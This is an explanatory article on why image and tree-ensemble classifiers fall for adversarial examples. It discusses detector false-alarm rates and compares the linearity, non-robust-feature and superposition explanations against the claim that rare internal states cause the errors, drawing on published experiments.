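### False alarms

A detector can also fail by rejecting too many natural inputs. The theorem by Devos and colleagues allows for natural inputs that reach unlikely combinations of leaves. An unaltered loan application with an unusual mix of age, income and debts may be one of them. If a fixed detector wrongly rejects that application, it will do so every time the application is submitted.

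How much false alarms matter depends on how common attacks are. In the earlier example, 100 of 100,000 inputs are adversarial. A detector that flags 90% of those and 5% of natural inputs raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so under 2% of its alarms are correct.

For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only 90 natural inputs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. With the single-range monitor's MNIST rates of about 97% detection and 0.9% false alarms, it would still raise roughly 97 true alarms and 899 false ones.

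This problem is hard to see in test sets because they contain so many attacks. The next table keeps the rates at 90% and 5% and varies only the mixture of inputs.

| Natural inputs per adversarial example | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 999 | 1.8% |

Devos and colleagues found that the OC-score's AUC was stable between one and ten natural inputs per adversarial example. As the ratio rises from one to ten, the share of alarms that are correct falls by about a third.

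High message rates add to the difficulty. On the faster car networks, a detector has 112 microseconds to check each message, and at that rate it handles about 8,900 messages a second. A false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 450 alarms a second, and a rate of 0.1% would still mean about nine.

Some false alarms are still useful. Devos and colleagues describe their method as part of learning with a reject option, in which a model declines to predict when it is likely to be wrong, for example because an input is unlike the training data. If the model would have misclassified many of the flagged natural inputs, rejecting them prevents ordinary errors as well as attacks. The evidence is mixed, since MACS scores helped to identify natural errors on CIFAR-100 but the single-layer Mahalanobis score on VGG16 did not.

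An operator can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but the detector then accepts inputs with rarer internal states. An informed attacker has more inputs to choose from, so may need a smaller perturbation to get past the detector.

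## Other explanations and what they predict about internal states

Several explanations of adversarial examples do not involve rare internal states. If one of them accounts for the errors, the rare states that detectors pick up may be only a by-product of the attack.

### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that many tiny changes add up to a large one. Consider a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights w₁ to wₙ. An attacker may change each input by at most ε. Changing input i by ηᵢ shifts the sum by wᵢηᵢ, which is largest when ηᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The largest possible shift is therefore

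ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the average absolute weight. The limit ε applies to each input separately, but the shift grows with the number of inputs.

For example, suppose n = 1,000, every weight is +0.1 or −0.1, and ε = 0.01. The attacker can shift the sum by 0.01 × 100 = 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.03. With ten inputs, the attacker could shift the sum by only 0.01.

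Suppose that the sum averages +0.8 for class A and −0.8 for class B, that it varies normally within each class with a standard deviation of 0.6, and that the model predicts A when the sum is positive. The model classifies about 91% of natural inputs correctly. The attack lowers the sum for a typical member of class A from 0.8 to −0.2, so the model labels it B, and overall accuracy falls to about 37%. But −0.2 is only one standard deviation from the class B average, so the model makes this error without the unit taking a rare value.

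The attack might still be detectable from other units. It hardly changes a unit whose weights are unrelated to those of the targeted unit, so if the two usually rise and fall together on natural inputs, the attack produces an unusual combination of activations. Under the linear explanation, rare internal states can occur, but they aren't needed to explain the error.

FGSM applies the same idea to a whole network by shifting each input value by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that locally increases the network's error. Goodfellow and colleagues set ε to a quarter of the pixel range on MNIST, which leaves the digits legible because nearly all pixels are black or white. A linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of altered digits with an average confidence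 of 97.6%. When they gradually increased ε for one digit, the wrong labels persisted over a wide range. This fits the linear explanation better than the idea that errors lie in narrow pockets.

The group also tested a radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only near one point in input space. It misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on natural digits. This result is consistent with both explanations, because linear units keep extrapolating into regions that the training data don't cover, and Goodfellow and colleagues themselves criticized linear models as overconfident outside the data distribution.

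The linear explanation depends on a network being roughly linear around each input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by finding the linear regions along straight lines through input space. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, and lines in the FGSM direction crossed them more densely than lines in random directions. The paper concludes that the assumption is false. That may go too far, because the slope can change so little at each crossing that the network is still nearly linear along the whole line. An attack that changes the units' sums much more than noise does should also switch more units. The crossings show that attacks switch many units, but not that the resulting activation patterns are rare among training inputs.

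### Non-robust features

In the example with 1,000 inputs, each input could be almost useless by itself. If the inputs vary independently and contribute equally, each one's average differs by only 0.016 between the classes, while its standard deviation within a class is about 0.19. Together, the inputs classify 91% of natural examples correctly. An attacker who can move each input by 0.01 can push a typical example past the midpoint between the classes, because 0.01 is more than half of the difference between the averages.

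Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that image datasets contain many such patterns. They call any number computed from the input a feature. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if small perturbations can destroy or reverse that correlation. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), the correlation that remains under attack for a linear feature with weights a is

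usefulness − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖_Σ

For an attacker who can change every input by ε, ‖a‖\* is the sum of the absolute weights. ‖a‖_Σ is the feature's standard deviation over all natural inputs. In the example, the usefulness is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 1, so the attack lowers the usefulness to 0.8 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.2. The feature now points to the wrong class on average. For linear features, the two explanations use the same arithmetic, but Ilyas and colleagues add that the patterns are real properties of the data.

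Their main experiment tested this addition as follows:

1. Train a classifier on ordinary images.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random from all the classes (so that it is occasionally the right one) or by a fixed rule, such as calling every cat a dog.
3. Perturb the image slightly until the classifier assigns it the target class.
4. Give the image that class as its new label, although it still looks like the original to a person.
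5. Train a new network on only these images, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered test images. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
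| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the fixed rule, a network that learned only from the visible content would label real cats as dogs and do worse than guessing. A network could reach 43.7% only by learning something from the perturbations that also holds for natural images.

This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the causal claim, in which perturbations work only by pushing the first classifier into states where training left its output arbitrary. If that were true, the link between a perturbation and its target label would be a quirk of that classifier, and a network that learned the link would gain nothing useful for classifying natural images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) makes the same argument about quirks in general. The perturbations in this experiment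 evidently contained patterns that also indicate the target class in ordinary photographs.

The experiment did not measure internal states, so the correlation claim could still hold. A perturbed image of a cat has a cat's shape and faint patterns typical of dogs. If natural images rarely combine the two, the network's activations may be unusual even though it is responding to each part normally.

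Ilyas and colleagues also removed non-robust features from the data. They used a network that had learned to resist attacks through adversarial training. For each training image, they altered an unrelated image until it produced the same response in this network's last hidden layer as the training image did. The new image should contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy both on normal test images and under attack. When the group built the images with a non-robust network instead, the newly trained network was accurate but had almost no robustness. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) reported the same broad pattern for ordinary training on robust and non-robust datasets.

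The robust dataset has one image for each original, so there's no obvious reason it would cover more of the possible internal states. If it doesn't, the change in robustness came from which features the network learned, not from better coverage. Comparing the activations of the two networks would show whether coverage differs.

### Replies to the experiment

Perturbations aimed at random targets might also contain traces of robust features. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on normal test images after training on the random-target set, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target set. Some of the 63.3% accuracy in the table for the random-target set may therefore come from robust features, which is less likely for the 43.7% for the fixed-target set.

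Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes, used it to label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Wallace concluded that the labels carry information about the first network, so training on them partly copies it.

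Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying a network's features helps on natural images only if those features are useful. This defends their conclusion that the first network relied on real patterns. But Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from a model's mistakes on unaltered images as well as from adversarial examples.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack that avoids useful features. It searches for a perturbation that makes one network assign the target label while ten other networks trained on the same task still assign the correct one. The table compares this attack with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10. Both attacks change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255 and use a fixed rule to choose the target label.

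| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed on the original network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that give a newly trained network the same wrong label | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Normal test accuracy after training on the relabelled images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Accuracy when the test labels follow the same wrong rule | 40.4% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's images learned almost only the visible content and associated it with the wrong labels. His perturbations therefore contained little that helps to classify natural images. They seem to exploit quirks of one network, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls such cases "adversarial bugs".

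The causal claim remains most plausible for those bugs, which might come from internal states that training never constrained, though a quirk can have other origins. In another experiment, Nakkiran generated nearly uniform black or white images with slight pixel noise and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A linear classifier can separate the two groups even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data, but once it fitted 99.9% of their labels, a change of 0.01 reversed nearly every prediction. This fragility came from fitting the wrong labels. The training images were the same at both stages, so a lack of training data in some region does not explain the change by itself.

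Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have several causes. Their account explains transfer better than the causal claim does, at least for PGD. They trained five architectures on the fixed-target images, and the architectures that learned most from the perturbations were also the ones that adversarial examples fooled most often. Lu and colleagues attribute transfer to unfamiliar activation patterns, which would not explain this correlation.

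### Superposition

A network can represent more features than a layer has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition. Each feature then corresponds to a direction in the layer's activations, and the directions cannot all be at right angles. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, with every direction of length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

aⱼ + Σᵢ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i other than j

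The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small, because most features are absent from any natural input. Suppose that 50 other features each have a dot product of 0.1 with feature j, and a natural input contains three of them at strength 1. They add 0.3 to the reading of feature j, and the network can learn to ignore readings that small. An attacker who activates all 50 at strength 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading, which looks as if feature j were present.

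No single feature is unusually strong in this attack, but natural inputs may never contain all 50 features at once. Superposition is therefore the closest to the original hypothesis among the explanations that do not start from rare states. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attackers can activate features "in combinations natural data never produces".

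The layer's activations need not be rare, however. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An input with the first feature at strength 0.6 and the second at 0.8 produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). An ordinary input with only the third feature, at strength 1, produces the same activations. Even if the first two features never occur together in natural inputs, a detector that examines only this layer cannot tell the two inputs apart. It would need to examine an earlier layer where the features are still separate. The attack by Sabour and colleagues copies another image's late-layer activations, which shows that real networks have similar ambiguities, whether or not superposition causes them.

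### Testing superposition in small networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They varied how often each feature was present, because networks use more superposition when features are rarer. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, except for a marked dip in vulnerability where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and it often made networks more robust than the remaining superposition would predict. Robustness therefore depends on the arrangement of the features as well as their number.

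Stevinson and colleagues used a task in which every input contains evidence for several classes and the correct label is the class with the most. They could recompute the correct label after each attack, so they did not have to assume that small perturbations leave it unchanged. Their networks squeezed the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. For such a network, the most effective ℓ2 perturbation for changing class j to class k is proportional to

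Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ holds the weights leading into the narrow layer, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. PGD perturbations had a cosine similarity with this prediction of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random directions.

This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks. The network is linear, and the formula gives the direction in which the difference between the two class scores rises fastest. A gradient attack should roughly follow that direction in any linear network, with or without superposition.

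Removing the compression was a better test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the others. 1,000 attempts then produced no adversarial example, because any change that altered the prediction also altered the correct label. In another experiment, the group kept one class at right angles to the rest, and attacks between the other classes did not change that class's inputs. Superposition therefore causes adversarial examples in this setting. Stevinson and colleagues claim that it is sufficient, but not that it is necessary.

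Attacks also transferred more often between separately trained networks that arranged their features similarly. When correlations in the data forced nearly identical arrangements, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when the data didn't constrain the arrangement and the networks learned different ones.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final one. For each successful attack, they used the final layer's weights to predict how the perturbation would affect the classes it was not aimed at, and compared this with the actual effect. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten, enough for each class to have its own dimension. They found the same trend on three other datasets. These correlations do not measure how easily attacks succeed.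 The two-dimensional model was also a poor classifier, with 58.7% accuracy compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition in ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet using sparse autoencoders, which learn to describe a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large set. These autoencoders should reconstruct activations less accurately when a layer represents more features. They reconstructed the activations of robust networks better than those of ordinary ones. Reconstruction quality is an indirect measure of superposition, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to change the amount of superposition in a network of this size and observe the effect on robustness.

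They also counted how many of these features were active for 100,000 images of each kind.

| Stage of the network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Layer 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Layer 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Layer 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Layer 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

In layer 4, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as unaltered images. The autoencoder takes only activations as input, so the activations for PGD images must have differed from natural ones. This supports the correlation claim for PGD, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. An autoencoder fitted to natural activations may need extra features to describe any unfamiliar activation, and there was no comparison with random noise.

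FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many features in layer 4. If most of these images misled the network, an error does not require a large number of active features. But FGSM usually fails more often than PGD, and an average over all images may include many failed attacks. A count also does not show which features were active together.

### Predictions compared

Known attacks could produce rare internal states under every explanation in the table, so better detection results alone cannot distinguish between the explanations. Other kinds of results could count against each one.

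| Explanation | Why the model errs | Expected internal state | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states (the causal claim) | Later layers, or the sum over the trees, are unreliable on unfamiliar states | Rare where the error arises | The error remains after the rare part of the state becomes ordinary |
| Off-manifold inputs | The decision boundary passes close to the data in directions the data seldom vary | Rare only if the model keeps unfamiliar directions separate | Attacks work as easily when confined to the manifold |
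| Linearity | Many small changes add up in a weighted sum | The sum can be ordinary, but its combination with other units may be rare | Clearly non-linear models make equally confident errors |
| Non-robust features | The perturbation adds real evidence for the wrong class | Features typical of the wrong class alongside robust features of the original class | Training on the perturbations teaches nothing about natural images |
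| Superposition | Many weakly active features interfere with another | An unusual combination of features, though the compressed layer may look ordinary | Networks without compression are equally vulnerable |

Nakkiran's attack produced the result in the fourth row for one kind of adversarial example, while PGD produced the opposite result, so different explanations can be right about different attacks.

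### Interventions that could separate the explanations

Lu and colleagues suggested pruning units that the training data never use. If a ReLU unit is off for every training image, fixing it at zero leaves all the training predictions unchanged. Researchers could then attack the pruned network and measure whether the smallest successful perturbation had grown. They would need to generate new adversarial examples, since the old ones may fail only because they were tuned to the unpruned network. For comparison, they could prune the same number of rarely used units.

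Combinations unseen in training are harder to remove from a network, because nearly every natural image produces one. A tree ensemble could treat each unseen combination of leaves as the nearest one from training. In the five-tree example, the adversarial combination differs from the positive training combination in two trees and from the negative one in three, so the modified ensemble still predicts the positive class. The error remains even though every prediction now relies on a combination from training, which suggests that the position of the thresholds causes it. Researchers could make the same change to real ensembles and count how many adversarial examples still cause errors.

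Researchers could run a similar test on a single input to a network. They could find which of an adversarial image's activations fall outside the range seen in training, move each to the nearest value inside it, and run the remaining layers. If the network then gave the correct label, the out-of-range values probably contributed to the error. Any large enough change might restore the label, so researchers would also need a control that makes equally large changes to activations that stay within their ranges. The test would miss unusual combinations of ordinary values. Testing those would require moving the whole set of activations towards those of a similar training image.

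Training can also expose a network to some of the internal states it rarely uses. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random noise that moved every pixel up or down by as much as their attack, FGSM. The attack still fooled the network 86.2% of the time. Training on adversarial examples reduced the rate for a larger network from 89.4% to 17.9%. Familiarity with noisy inputs was therefore not enough, but random noise barely shifts a weighted sum, so it may never have produced the internal states that the attack did. A closer test of whether rare states matter would train a network on correctly labelled inputs that produce them, chosen without using the direction of the attack.

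Widening a layer could help test superposition against the causal claim. Superposition predicts that the network becomes more robust, because features have more room and should interfere less. The simplest version of the causal claim predicts that the network becomes easier to attack, or at least no harder, because the same training data has more possible states to cover. In the experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, widening the layer until every class had its own direction removed all the adversarial examples, though only in a small linear network.

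Researchers could compare Nakkiran's attack with PGD on a single network by making adversarial examples with each, matching the examples for perturbation size and confidence, and measuring how rare their internal states are. If rare states cause the errors that useful features do not cause, Nakkiran's examples should have rarer states than the PGD examples, and making those states ordinary should also correct more of them.
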